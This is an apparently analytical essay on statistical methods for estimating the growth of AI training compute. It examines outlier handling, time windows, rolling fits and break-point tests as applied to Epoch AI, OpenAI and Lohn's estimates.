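penalty = k|r| − k² / 2, if |r| is greater than k

In Huber regression, a model's pull on the line stops growing once the model is further than k from it. With k at 0.3 OOMs, a factor of two, the estimate in the example improves from 2.9x to 3.3x/year. It is still too low because the two outliers keep a limited pull, and both raise the early part of the line. Huber regression also gives little protection against an error in the first or last model, which has high leverage and can drag the line so close to itself that its residual looks ordinary.

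None of these methods can restore models that the outliers kept out of the sample. A robust fit to Epoch's seven record-setting models would still lack the four that the AlphaGo pair kept out, so the analyst would have to remove the pair and select the records again. Robust methods also estimate compute growth among typical models in the sample, so they are unsuitable for studying extreme runs.

The simplest alternative is to report the result with and without the disputed models. Epoch AI did this for growth since 2018, giving 4.2x/year without the AlphaGo models and 3.3x/year with them. A forecaster still has to choose between the two figures, and each further choice handled this way doubles the number of results. But for two identifiable models with a known effect, reporting both adds only one row to a table and lets readers who disagree with the exclusion use the other figure.

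## Start dates, end dates and rolling windows

Between 2018 and 2022, three analyses of training compute growth estimated doubling times of 3.4 months, more than two years, and 5.7 months. Each covered different years.

| Analysis | Years covered | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | 2012 to 2018 | 15 | 3.4 months |
| Alignment Forum critique (2021) | 2018 to 2021 | 7 added to OpenAI's 15 | more than 2 years |
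| Epoch AI (2022) | 2012 to 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months |

### OpenAI's window, 2012 to 2018

OpenAI chose well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. The original chart caption, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, gave the line of best fit a doubling time of 3.43 months. The text of the original post rounded this to 3.5 months, and OpenAI later wrote 3.4.

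The endpoints, AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, give nearly the same rate, but growth between them was very uneven. Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from December 2015, used 0.30 petaflop/s-days, the most of any pre-2016 system for which OpenAI published calculations. Compute doubled every 6.6 months from AlexNet to Deep Speech 2, and every 1.8 months from Deep Speech 2 to AlphaGo Zero. The same endpoint method, applied to data through the end of 2015, would have given 3.5x/year instead of more than 11x.

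According to OpenAI, most results until 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and large runs from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100, because adding more chips brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, much larger training batches, automated searches over network designs and Google's TPU chips raised that limit, which helps to explain the acceleration. OpenAI's window therefore ends just after a burst of growth that peaked with AlphaGo Zero, the outlier discussed in the previous section.

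Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that the cost of the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. At that pace, the largest technology companies would be running a $20 billion experiment in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years. He described his figures as upper bounds, and the trend broke well before spending came near them.

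### The critique's window, 2018 to 2021

The 2021 critique added estimates for newer large models to OpenAI's chart. On the extended chart, the compute used in the largest run doubled around ten times in the three years to 2018 and less than once in the next three. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

The critique's result depends heavily on its end date. The table measures growth from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It uses the critique's ratio of 1.5 between GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero, and Epoch AI's current list for growth after GPT-3.

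| Last model | Release | Multiple of AlphaGo Zero | Growth factor | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1.5 | 1.2x/year | 53 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | October 2021 | 4.2 | 1.4x/year | 23 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 12 | 1.7x/year | 15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 102 | 2.4x/year | 10 |

Moving the end date by less than three years shortens the doubling time from more than four years to ten months. The critique was right that OpenAI's trend had ended, but the near-standstill it found was temporary.

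The starting figure, for AlphaGo Zero, is also in doubt. Epoch's current list gives it 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times less than Carey's figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used more compute to play games than to learn from them, by a similar factor, so the lower figure may leave out self-play. If the lower figure were right, Google's 2016 translation system would hold the record before 2018. GPT-3 used 47 times as much compute as that system 44 months later, a doubling time of 7.9 months, so there would be no standstill.

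### Epoch's refit of the same years

To find out why its result differed from OpenAI's, Epoch AI refitted its 2022 data over OpenAI's window, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017, then over the remaining years and the whole period. The paper's text misdates AlphaZero to December 2018, but its table has the correct date.

| Models | AlexNet to AlphaZero | AlphaZero to February 2022 | Whole period |
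|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3.7 months (31 models) | 4.5 months (62) | 5.7 months (93) |
| Regular-scale models | 4.5 months (24) | 4.2 months (47) | 5.7 months (72) |
| Large-scale models, from September 2015 | 3.0 months (7) | 8.7 months (15) | 10.7 months (19) |

For the years OpenAI studied, Epoch's doubling time is 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, although Epoch used twice as many models and did not require them to have used a lot of compute for their time. Most of the difference between OpenAI's 3.4 months and Epoch's 5.7 months for the whole decade therefore comes from the choice of time window. The rate is uncertain even for OpenAI's years, because the 95% interval from Epoch's 31 models runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes both estimates.

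The last column of the table is surprising. In every row, growth over the whole period is slower than in either part.

### How a pooled slope can be lower than both parts

On a chart of log compute, a single line fitted to all the points is flatter than the separate lines for 2012–2017 and 2017–2022. The 2012–2017 line for all models climbs from 10^16 to 10^21 FLOP. The 2017–2022 line starts at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower than where the first line ended, and climbs to 10^23. Because of this drop, the single line has to pass below the end of the first line and above the start of the second.

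The slope formula makes this exact. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ models, average dates t̄₁ and t̄₂, and average log compute ȳ₁ and ȳ₂, the pooled slope is a weighted average of three slopes:

pooled slope = (S₁ b₁ + S₂ b₂ + B b₁₂) / (S₁ + S₂ + B)

b₁₂ = (ȳ₂ − ȳ₁) / (t̄₂ − t̄₁)

B = (t̄₂ − t̄₁)² × n₁ n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the slopes within the two groups, and S₁ and S₂ are each group's sum of squared distances between its dates and their average. The slope of the line joining the centres of the two groups is b₁₂. The pooled slope can fall below both b₁ and b₂ only if b₁₂ is below both.

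Epoch's published figures allow a rough estimate of the pooled slope, which is a weighted average of the slopes within the two windows and the slope between their centres. If the models are evenly spread within each window, the weights are 11% and 15% for the slopes within the windows and 74% for the slope between the centres. The slopes within the windows are 0.98 and 0.80 OOMs per year. The centres are 2.85 OOMs and 4.7 years apart, so the slope between them is 0.61 OOMs per year. The weighted average is 0.68 OOMs per year, a doubling time of 5.3 months. The published figure is 5.7 months, and rounding and uneven dates could account for the difference. If the 2017–2022 line had started where the 2012–2017 line ended, the pooled doubling time would have been about 4.1 months.

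The drop partly reflects where Epoch cut the data. When the same paper splits the data at 2016 instead, the doubling time is 5.3 months for 2010 to 2016 and 6.7 months for 2016 to 2022, compared with 5.6 months for the whole period. The level rises about threefold at the 2016 split. The December 2017 cut comes straight after AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which pull up the end of the 2012–2017 line, where leverage is highest.

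Chance may also have contributed to the 1.3 OOM drop, which has a standard error of roughly 0.6, based on scatter inferred from the published R² values. A drop of about two standard errors is weak evidence that typical training compute fell in late 2017, especially as the dividing date follows a cluster of unusually large runs.

Epoch offered two interpretations of its refit. In the first, a single trend slowed after 2017, from a four-month to a five-month doubling time. In the second, a separate trend of large-scale models split off in late 2015, and OpenAI had mixed the two trends. Epoch favoured the second because it better predicted developments after 2017 and because a sharp change in funding could explain the large models.

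The refit only partly supports the two-trend account. Removing the large-scale models shrinks the drop in level from twentyfold to about fivefold, but it doesn't remove the discrepancy, as it should if mixing the two kinds of model were the cause. The regular-scale models still double every 4.5 and 4.2 months in the two parts and every 5.7 months overall. For OpenAI's window, removing the large-scale models lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, less than half the way to 5.7. Extending the window therefore explains more of the difference from OpenAI's estimate than separating the models does.

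### Changing the start year

A trend fitted to a long series needs a start date because growth was much slower before about 2010. When OpenAI added systems from 1959 to 2012, it found that their compute doubled about every two years, though it aimed only for order-of-magnitude accuracy in those older estimates. Epoch's 2022 data give a doubling time of 21.3 months for 1952 to 2009. A single line fitted from the 1950s to 2018 would have averaged two very different rates.

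Analysts disagree about whether the fast period began in 2010 or 2012. The usual choice is 2012, the year of AlexNet. Epoch preferred 2010 because by then researchers were training large models on graphics chips, deep networks had achieved competitive results, and speech recognition researchers were moving to deep learning. The choice hardly affects the doubling time, which is 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 from 2012. The later start drops seven of the 98 models and widens the 95% interval from 5.0–6.2 to 4.9–6.7 months. The doubling time before the break is slightly more sensitive, falling from 21.3 to 19.6 months if that period runs to 2011.

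Epoch AI tested later start dates in its breakdown of compute into chip speed, chip quantity and training time. Its main fit covers 63 frontier models from 2018 onwards, excluding models fine-tuned from others. Epoch reports "highly similar" results for start years from 2017 to 2019. This suggests that small changes in the start date matter little, but the three samples share most of their models, so their results were likely to agree.

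The largest change was in chip speed, which grew 1.6x/year from 2017 but 1.4x/year from 2018. Over five years, these rates give about tenfold and fivefold growth. Chip speed jumps with each new generation, so a trend line's slope depends on whether it starts before or after a jump. Epoch's rules for assigning chip speeds may have added to the difference. Some chips can train faster with 16-bit numbers but lack specialised circuits for it. For these chips, Epoch assumes the faster speed only for models published after 22 June 2017, unless there is documentation to the contrary. Models from early 2017 therefore get a lower chip speed, which steepens a line that starts with them.

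End dates can matter more than start dates. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to frontier models from 2010 gives growth of 5.3x per year if it ends in May 2024, and 6.9x per year if it ends in June 2020, just after GPT-3.

### Window length and precision

A shorter window describes recent growth better but gives a less certain slope. The formula for the slope's standard error shows how much less certain. If dates spread evenly over a window of W years, the average squared distance from the middle of the window is:

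(1/W) ∫ u² du, from −W/2 to W/2, = W²/12

With n models, Σ (t − t̄)² is therefore about nW²/12. Substituting this into the formula for the standard error, with σ as the scatter of models around the line, gives:

standard error of the slope ≈ σ √12 / (W √n)

If developers release r models per year, n = rW and the formula becomes:

standard error of the slope ≈ σ √12 / (√r × W^1.5)

Halving the window multiplies the standard error of the estimated growth rate by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The shorter span of dates contributes a factor of 2, and having half as many models contributes a factor of 1.4.

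Epoch's 2024 growth estimates for notable models are much less precise over a short window. The 90% interval is 3.7x to 4.6x per year for 2010 to May 2024, and 1.5x to 11.8x for February 2022 to May 2024. Shortening the window from 14.4 years to 2.25 multiplies the standard error by 6.4, and having fewer models increases it further. The short window would contain about 120 of the 333 estimates Epoch had in 2024 if the share matches Epoch's current list, where 141 of about 390 notable models up to May 2024 date from February 2022 or later.

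Epoch's cross-validation error for notable models implies a scatter of about 1.8 OOMs. With that scatter, the formula gives a standard error of 0.25 OOMs per year for the short window, and a 90% interval of 1.7x to 11.5x per year around Epoch's estimate of 4.4x. This is close to the published interval, so the short window and wide scatter are enough to explain the published interval's width.

Epoch took the 4.4x estimate as a sign that the trend had held, but the estimate is also compatible with much slower or faster growth. Its interval contains both the 2.3x/year that Epoch found for large-scale models in 2022 and the 11.5x/year implied by OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time. The 27 months of data on notable models therefore could not have revealed a return to either rate.

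The next table applies the formula to frontier models, assuming true growth of 4x/year, a scatter of 0.73 OOMs and nine new models a year, roughly the rate in Epoch's sample since 2018.

| Window (years) | Models | Standard error (OOMs/year) | Expected 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72 | 0.04 | 3.5x to 4.6x/year |
| 4 | 36 | 0.11 | 2.7x to 6.0x/year |
| 2 | 18 | 0.30 | 1.3x to 12x/year |
| 1 | 9 | 0.84 | 0.2x to 97x/year |

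Switching to notable models would not make the growth estimate more precise. Roughly six times as many come out each year, but they scatter about 2.5 times as much around their trend, so the two effects nearly cancel.

Under these assumptions, a window must be about six years long for a 90% interval centred on 4x/year to exclude 5x. The data therefore cannot support claims that growth has moved from one end of Epoch's 4 to 5x range to the other within two or three years.

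### Rolling fits

A rolling fit estimates the growth rate over many date ranges instead of one. The analyst picks a window length, such as five years, fits a line to the models in the first five years and records its slope. The analyst then moves the window forward by a year and repeats. Plotting the slopes in order shows how the estimated growth rate changes with the dates.

There seems to be no published rolling fit for training compute, but Epoch's online list of notable models is enough for a simple one. The table shows lines fitted to the largest listed model of each calendar year, over every run of five years. The last column replaces the list's figure for AlphaGo Zero with the 2018 figure of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which makes AlphaGo Zero the largest model of 2017.

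| Window | Growth, current list | Growth, 2018 figure for AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 10.6x/year | 10.6x/year |
| 2013–2017 | 4.3x/year | 12.4x/year |
| 2014–2018 | 2.1x/year | 3.6x/year |
| 2015–2019 | 3.2x/year | 3.2x/year |
| 2016–2020 | 3.5x/year | 2.1x/year |
| 2017–2021 | 6.8x/year | 2.4x/year |
| 2018–2022 | 4.2x/year | 4.2x/year |
| 2019–2023 | 4.2x/year | 4.2x/year |
| 2020–2024 | 3.6x/year | 3.6x/year |
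| 2021–2025 | 3.9x/year | 3.9x/year |

The last column reproduces much of the dispute between OpenAI and its critics. The window that ends in 2017 gives 12.4x/year, a doubling time of 3.3 months. The window that ends in 2020 gives 2.1x/year, a doubling time of 11 months, because AlphaGo Zero is now near the start of the window and flattens the fitted line instead of steepening it. When 2017 leaves the window, the estimate rises from 2.4x to 4.2x/year, mostly because one old model has dropped out. On a plot, this rise could easily be mistaken for an acceleration in 2022.

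These slopes are rough, because each line has only five points and a typical scatter of 0.4 OOMs gives a 90% interval of about a factor of two either way. The 2025 figure covers only the months up to September. The four windows starting in 2018 or later give estimates between 3.6x and 4.2x/year, close to Epoch's preferred 4.2x for frontier models. Neighbouring windows share four of their five years, so this agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between four separate samples would be. The windows 2018–2022 and 2021–2025 overlap by only two years, so their agreement is more informative.

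An analyst can instead fix the number of models in each window, for example the latest forty. This keeps a burst of releases from dominating one window, but as releases become more frequent, the window covers less time and the standard error rises in inverse proportion.

The slope of a rolling fit also responds only gradually to a change in the trend. A window of the latest five years estimates growth around its midpoint, two and a half years ago. Shortening the window to two years would cut this lag to one year but make the standard error about four times as large.

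## Testing whether the growth rate changed

Slopes fitted over short windows move by chance, so a slope that drifts as the window moves does not show that growth changed. A more direct check is to fit a straight line and a bent line to the same models and test whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would. Epoch AI did this in 2024 and found no reliable change among notable models, but strong evidence that growth among frontier models slowed around 2018, to 4.2x per year. The estimated size of that slowdown depends on the type of bend allowed, and the evidence for it is weaker than the test scores suggest.

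### The four curves

Epoch fitted four types of curve to the logarithm of training compute. In the equations below, y is log10 of compute, t is the release date in years, and τ is the date of a possible break.

Simple exponential: y = a + b t

Kink: y = a + b t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Jump: y = a + b t before τ, and y = a′ + b′ t from τ onwards

Hyperbolic: y = a − p log10(t₀ − t)

The simple exponential is the straight line used so far. The kinked line has slope b before a break at τ and b + c after it, and the two parts meet at the break. Epoch labels this curve "discrete acceleration" in its tables, even when c is negative and growth slows. The jump consists of two separate lines, so both the level and the slope can change abruptly at τ.

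Hyperbolic growth speeds up continuously, with no break. In one of its several forms, the growth rate at time t is 0.43 p / (t₀ − t) OOMs per year. This rate doubles whenever the time left until t₀ halves, and becomes infinite at t₀. The curve makes no sense as a long-range forecast, so analysts use it to check for steady acceleration within the data.

### How Epoch compared them

For the kink and the jump, Epoch tried different dates for τ, excluding any that left fewer than ten models on one side, and kept the date with the lowest BIC. It then compared the best version of each curve with the straight line, using BIC, a chi-squared test and cross-validation, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 bootstrap resamples.

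The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of models, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted curve. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then apart from a constant:

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n

RSS is the sum of squared residuals. A curve that passes closer to the models has a smaller first term, and each extra parameter adds ln n to the second. For the 333 notable models, an extra parameter adds 5.8 points, so it lowers the score only if it reduces the squared error by more than 1.7%. With 100 models, the reduction has to be more than 4.5%.

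Only differences between BIC scores matter. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) treats a difference below 2 as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence, and 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

The chi-squared test also uses the two log-likelihoods, converting the gap between them into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the straight line were the true trend. Cross-validation instead fits each curve ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the models each time, and measures the prediction error on the omitted models. It needs no penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that bends to follow noise usually predicts the omitted models badly.

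### Notable models

For notable models released from 2010 to May 2024, the straight line has the lowest BIC score.

| Curve | BIC relative to straight line | Resamples in which it beat the straight line | Cross-validation error | Latest growth rate (90% interval) | Break date (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | – | 3.27 | 4.1x/year (3.7x to 4.6x) | – |
| Kink | +6.2 | 42% | 3.27 | 5.6x/year (3.9x to 107,000x) | Dec 2018 (Nov 2013 to Oct 2023) |
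| Jump | +9.5 | 46% | 3.28 | 4.6x/year (2.4x to 160 million x) | Dec 2018 (Apr 2013 to Oct 2023) |
| Hyperbolic | +2.7 | 24% | 3.24 | – | – |

The hyperbolic curve has the lowest cross-validation error, but only by 1%. Epoch concluded that no alternative was robustly better than the straight line and that it could not rule out an acceleration. The straight line's lead of 6.2 points over the kink is strong evidence on Lohn's scale, although it only slightly exceeds the penalty for one parameter.

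The very high upper limits come from resamples with a break near the end of the data. A break in October 2023 leaves seven months of models after it. With ten models in that period and a scatter of 1.8 OOMs, the slope of a line fitted to them has a standard error of about 3.4 OOMs per year, so the data barely constrain it. Epoch's minimum of ten models per segment is too low for models with this much scatter.

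The shares of 42% and 46% also make a break look more likely than it is. Each resample repeats some models and omits others, which creates clumps that a flexible curve can fit. Epoch's results point to this bias. In the real data, the jump model's BIC score is 9.5 points worse than the straight line's, which falls outside the 90% interval from the resamples (13.1 points better to 9.0 points worse).

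### Frontier models with and without AlphaGo

In every resample of the running top ten, the kink and the jump had better BIC scores than the straight line, and the hyperbolic curve had a worse score. Epoch ran the analysis with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which it considers atypical because most of their compute went into simulated games.

| Sample | Curve | BIC relative to straight line | Cross-validation error | Latest growth rate (90% interval) | Break date (90% interval) |
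|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo | Straight line | 0 | 0.74 | 5.3x/year (4.9x to 5.7x) | – |
| With AlphaGo | Kink | −37.9 | 0.63 | 3.3x/year (2.8x to 4.1x) | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016 to Jan 2018) |
| With AlphaGo | Jump | −44.2 | 0.60 | 4.4x/year (3.7x to 5.3x) | Jun 2018 (Dec 2016 to Apr 2019) |
| With AlphaGo | Hyperbolic | +36.7 | 1.02 | – | – |
| Without AlphaGo | Straight line | 0 | 0.53 | 5.3x/year (4.9x to 5.7x) | – |
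| Without AlphaGo | Kink | −20.9 | 0.51 | 4.2x/year (3.6x to 4.9x) | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 to Aug 2019) |
| Without AlphaGo | Jump | −19.2 | 0.54 | 4.8x/year (3.8x to 6.0x) | Aug 2018 (Sep 2014 to Jun 2020) |
| Without AlphaGo | Hyperbolic | +39.1 | 0.76 | – | – |

The four estimates of recent growth run from 3.3x to 4.8x/year. Over five years, those rates multiply compute by about 410 and 2,600.

The kink fit gives a low later growth rate when the sample includes AlphaGo because its two lines have to meet. The two 2017 runs pull up the meeting point, so the later line starts too high and has to be flatter to pass through the models that followed. With a jump, the level can drop after 2017, so the later line can follow those models.

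With AlphaGo included, Epoch describes the kink as the best fit in its main text, with growth of 3.3x/year. But in its table, the jump has a BIC score 6.3 points lower and a lower cross-validation error, and a footnote also names the jump as the preferred curve. Choosing the curve with the lowest BIC score in each case gives 4.4x/year with AlphaGo and 4.2x/year without, so including AlphaGo hardly changes the estimate of recent growth.

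Without AlphaGo, the BIC scores of the kink and jump models differ by only 1.7 points. In the kink model, growth slowed in 2018 and stayed slower. The jump model allows a one-off change in level, followed by growth of 4.8x/year, and the interval for that rate includes the 5.3x/year from the straight-line fit. The data are therefore compatible with little or no lasting slowdown.

Cross-validation gives much less support for a break than the BIC scores do. Without AlphaGo, the kink reduces the error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the jump increases it slightly. Yet the BIC score and the size of the error together suggest a sample of about 100 models. With that many, a 21-point improvement in BIC means that the kink reduced the squared error on the models used to fit the curve by at least a quarter. If Epoch had assigned models to the ten parts at random, most of that improvement should have carried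 over to the models left out of each fit. The difference may arise because each part was a block of consecutive dates. The curve would then have had to extrapolate at both ends of the period, where a line with an uncertain slope predicts poorly.

Forecasters need a curve that extrapolates well. Epoch AI's later study *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a more suitable test for this, though on a different question: which of eight curves best describes the growth of benchmark performance. It fits each curve to data up to a cutoff date, measures the error on later data, then moves the cutoff forward by one observation and repeats. The main criterion is the error over the following six months. The study also drops one observation at a time to see whether the ranking of the curves changes. Applying the same procedure to training compute would test directly whether a line with a break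 in 2018 predicts the compute of later models better than a straight line.

Epoch also varied the size of the top group from five to twenty and found that a jump fitted better than a straight line at every size, by 38 to 53 BIC points. For the top ten, the advantage was 39.6 points, which is closer to the 44.2 points found with the AlphaGo runs than to the 19.2 found without them. The check therefore seems to include those runs, so it does not show how the slowdown varies with group size when they are excluded.

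### Lohn's test

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported a slowdown before Epoch did. His 2023 analysis used Epoch's data but included only models with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record-holder. A kinked line fitted these models much better than a straight one, with a BIC difference of 32. Epoch dates the slowdown in his data to around 2017. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes steep growth through most of the 2010s and slower growth at the start of the 2020s.

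Lohn also used the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty of 2 per parameter instead of ln n. By that measure, he estimated a one in fifty million chance that the straight line was better. The calculation assumes that one of the two curves is correct and that the models' errors are independent, so it greatly overstates how certain the slowdown is.

His sample is also sensitive to outliers, as Epoch pointed out. One extreme run raises the threshold for every later model until another run sets a new record. If AlphaGo Zero used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a later model needed 2 × 10^22 to qualify, and few reached that in the following two years. The sample then has a high point in 2017 followed by a gap, a pattern that favours a kink.

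Lohn thought high costs and diminishing returns were already discouraging developers from training larger models. He noted that the gaps between successive GPT models had lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and that OpenAI said in 2023 it was not training GPT-5. Longer gaps do not necessarily mean slower growth, because each model can be a larger step up in compute. Lohn cautioned that his result might not extend to all models, whose compute might be growing more smoothly, and that testing this would require a dataset representative of all models.

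### Language models and Google DeepMind

Epoch found no good evidence that the growth rate changed when it looked at all notable language models since June 2017. It did find a slowdown in mid-2020 when it looked at the ten largest language models at each date.

| Sample | Curve | BIC relative to straight line | Cross-validation error | Latest growth rate (90% interval) | Break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
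| Notable language models | Straight line | 0 | 2.96 | 9.5x/year (7.4x to 12.2x) | – |
| Notable language models | Kink | +10.5 | 3.02 | 6.5x/year (1.5x to 11,000x) | Sep 2019 |
| Notable language models | Jump | +12.1 | 3.22 | 71x/year (3.9x to 9,800x) | Nov 2022 |
| Notable language models | Hyperbolic | +10.5 | 3.05 | – | – |
| Top ten language models | Straight line | 0 | 0.51 | 10.0x/year (8.3x to 12.0x) | – |
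| Top ten language models | Kink | −14.9 | 0.42 | 5.0x/year (3.1x to 7.3x) | Jun 2020 |
| Top ten language models | Jump | −15.5 | 0.44 | 6.7x/year (3.5x to 9.3x) | Jun 2020 |
| Top ten language models | Hyperbolic | +18.7 | 0.64 | – | – |

The evidence for a break is stronger among top language models than among frontier models with AlphaGo excluded, because adding the break also lowers the cross-validation error by 18%. This break has a plausible cause too, since language models started far below the frontier and caught up with it around the time of GPT-3.

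The growth rate after the break is less certain. Epoch prefers the jump curve in its appendix but reports the kink's 5.0x/year in its main text. The two curves' BIC scores differ by 0.6 points, which is too little to choose between them, and the kink has a slightly lower cross-validation error, so reporting 5.0x/year is reasonable. However, growth at the jump's 6.7x/year would give about four times as much compute after five years as growth at 5.0x/year. Epoch acknowledged that the evidence was consistent with growth of up to 7x/year.

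Epoch treated its BIC scores differently for Google DeepMind. It kept the straight line, although the kink beat it by 26 points and the jump by 34, because both had higher cross-validation errors (1.42 for the kink and 1.50 for the jump, compared with 1.37 for the straight line). The kink and the jump also imply changes in opposite directions, with growth after January 2018 of 3.5x/year for the kink and 5.2x/year for the jump, compared with 4.9x/year for the straight line. By the same cross-validation standard, the case for a kink among frontier models without AlphaGo is marginal, because it rests on a 4% reduction in error.

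### Searching for the break date

Ordinary p-values assume that the analyst chose the break date before looking at the data, but Epoch tried many dates and kept the best one. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent tests give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates are not independent, because they split the models in almost the same way, so the actual chance of a false alarm depends on the length of the period and how the errors behave.

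The theory that gives the likelihood test its chi-squared distribution also assumes that every parameter has a true value to estimate. If growth never changed, there is no break date, so this assumption fails and the data contain no information about τ. Piepho and Ogutu (2003) make this point about kinked lines in *Inference for the break point in segmented regression* and build a test from results that Davies published in 1977 and 1987. Davies (2002) extended those results, in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, to linear models in which the size of the scatter is unknown, as it is for training compute.

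Economists met the same problem when they looked for changes in national output. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, derived tests for a single change at an unknown date, because the standard results on which test is best do not apply in that case. Bai and Perron derived tests for several changes and published critical values separately in 2003, which are cited in the *User's Guide* for EViews, a statistics program.

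Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured how much searching for a break date affects the test. He tested whether the trend in postwar US output had changed, using the F-statistic, which compares the squared errors of a broken and an unbroken line. He then generated 1,000 artificial series from a model with no break and ran the same test on each to see how large the F-statistic became by chance.

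| How the analyst sets the 5% threshold | F-statistic needed |
|---|---|
| Standard F distribution | 3.1 |
| Simulated series, date fixed in advance at mid-sample | 5.5 |
| Simulated series, date chosen to give the largest F | 10.2 |

The largest F-statistic in the real output data was 6.14. If there was no break, a value that large has a probability of about 0.3% under the standard distribution, but just over 40% in Christiano's simulations, which searched the data for the break date. Five dates looked significant by the standard test, but none remained significant after accounting for the search.

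Epoch's p-values for notable models have the same problem. They are 0.011 for the kink and 0.008 for the jump. Analysts would normally reject the straight line at these values, but it has the better BIC score. The F-statistic for the jump, calculated from the BIC scores, is well below Christiano's 10.2, so the low p-values are not convincing evidence of a break.

The break among frontier models passes this test. With AlphaGo excluded, Epoch's BIC scores for the jump imply an F-statistic of about 19 or more, nearly twice Christiano's strictest threshold. That threshold applies to 158 evenly spaced quarters of data and would be somewhat different for about 100 unevenly spaced models, but the margin is wide. Because Epoch searched for the break date, its published p-value of about one in seven million is meaningless as a probability, but the search does not account for the break.

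Some analysts avoid searching the data for a break by choosing one on other grounds. In its 2026 study of benchmark performance, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and to other models, although it also tried a curve with a break date chosen by BIC score. Choosing the break on other grounds offers limited protection against false breaks, because analysts usually know roughly what the data look like before they pick a date or grouping. Christiano warned that such informal choices are hard to correct for, and that the strictest threshold might miss real breaks.

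Searching for the break date affects the estimated growth rate after a break as well as the test for one. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems judge research experiments, tests for a change in trend at every release date with at least three models on each side. It then calculates a confidence interval for the later growth rate by choosing the break date again in each resample. Holding the date fixed gives a narrower interval. Epoch's 2024 intervals for the rate after a break also include uncertainty about the date, since Epoch repeated the date search in the resamples, but they do not include uncertainty about the choice between a kink and a jump.

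### Errors that move together

Christiano's threshold rises from 3.1 to 5.5 even when the analyst fixes the date in advance, because his simulated series have correlated errors. If output is above trend in one quarter, it is usually above trend in the next. A run of points above the line followed by a run below it looks like a bend, even though the underlying trend is straight. *Approximations to the p-values of tests for a change-point under non-standard conditions* (2016) likewise reports that critical values for data with a time trend vary considerably with the properties of the errors.

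Training compute data contain runs of related models that deviate from the trend in the same direction. AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero came from one company within a year, and all three were far above trend. Excluding the first two cuts the BIC advantage of a trend with a kink from 38 points to 21. Models trained on the same generation of chips can form weaker runs, which are harder to spot.

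The effective sample size from the bootstrap section gives a rough idea of how much correlated errors matter. If they reduced 100 models to the equivalent of 33, the improvement in likelihood would shrink to a third, and the kink's BIC advantage without AlphaGo would fall from 21 points to 3 or fewer, which is weak evidence at best. The true correlation is unknown, but BIC assumes it is zero, which is the most favourable assumption for a break.

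Log compute may have no fixed trend at all. If each developer sets the size of its next run relative to the largest one so far, an unusually large run raises all later ones, and the series behaves like a random walk. A random walk with steady average growth often looks like a straight line with one or two breaks. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists tests that distinguish the two among the field's three major advances of the previous fifteen years. *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change* (Harvey and Leybourne, 2013) covers how to date a break without knowing which kind of series it is. The usual method chooses the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals, which for a given type of curve is also the date with the lowest BIC score, the criterion Epoch uses.

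### A break that comes from the sample

The top-ten rule could produce a slowdown by itself, because it admits nearly every model in the early years and only the largest later on. As the rule becomes more selective, the fitted line climbs from near the average model towards the largest models. After that, the line rises only as fast as the largest models' compute grows.

Suppose compute grows 4x/year throughout, every model qualifies in 2010, and only the top fifth qualify by 2018. The top fifth of a normal distribution averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.5 OOMs for a scatter of 1.8 OOMs. Over eight years, this adds 0.3 OOMs per year, so the frontier line would rise about 8x/year until 2018 and 4x/year afterwards. The scatter above the average is probably smaller than 1.8 OOMs, but half the effect would still give nearly 6x/year before 2018.

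Epoch's estimates for the years before GPT-3 fit this pattern. From 2010 to June 2020, training compute grew 6.9x/year for frontier models and 3.2x/year for notable models. Since then the two rates have been close. Notable models, which are not subject to the top-ten rule, show no slowdown, and their kinked fit shows faster growth after 2018. Leading developers may also have scaled up faster than others before 2018, which would produce the same gap. A kink test on a constant share of each period's models, such as the top fifth, would help distinguish the two explanations.

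The simplest way to estimate recent growth is to start the fit in 2018. That start date excludes the two AlphaGo runs and the early years in which nearly every model qualified. Epoch AI's later fit to frontier models from 2018 onwards gave 4.17x/year, the same recent rate as the kinked fit without AlphaGo. This agreement supports a recent rate of about 4.2x/year, whether or not growth was faster earlier.

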